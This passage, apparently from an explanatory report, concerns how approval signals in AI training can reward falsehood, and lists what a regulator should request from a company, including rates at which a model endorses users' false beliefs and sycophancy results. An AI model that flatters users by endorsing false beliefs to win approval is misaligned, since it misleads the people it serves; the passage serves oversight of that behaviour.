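
Changing what a ranking rewards can also reduce the reach of unreliable sources, as Li and Gao's rule requiring some replies or quotations did in their simulation. The rule relies on a different kind of reaction and doesn't check whether a post is true. An AI developer can do better on factual questions by checking the answer and rewarding accuracy directly.

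### What an outside judge should ask to see

A regulator or independent evaluator who wants to know whether a company's approval signal rewards falsehood should ask for:

1. A list of the user reactions that affect training or release, with who gives them and how much each one counts.
2. The reward gap on questions with known answers, measured with the company's own reward model and with equally detailed endorsements and corrections. The highest scores matter as well as the averages.
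3. The rate at which the model endorses false beliefs before and after training on approval, with separate figures for small groups of users.
4. An accuracy check on a sample of the highly rated conversations used in training.
5. Sycophancy results from the app that the public uses, with memory switched on.
6. The test result that would block a release, and any case in which the company gave up some approval to make its answers more accurate.
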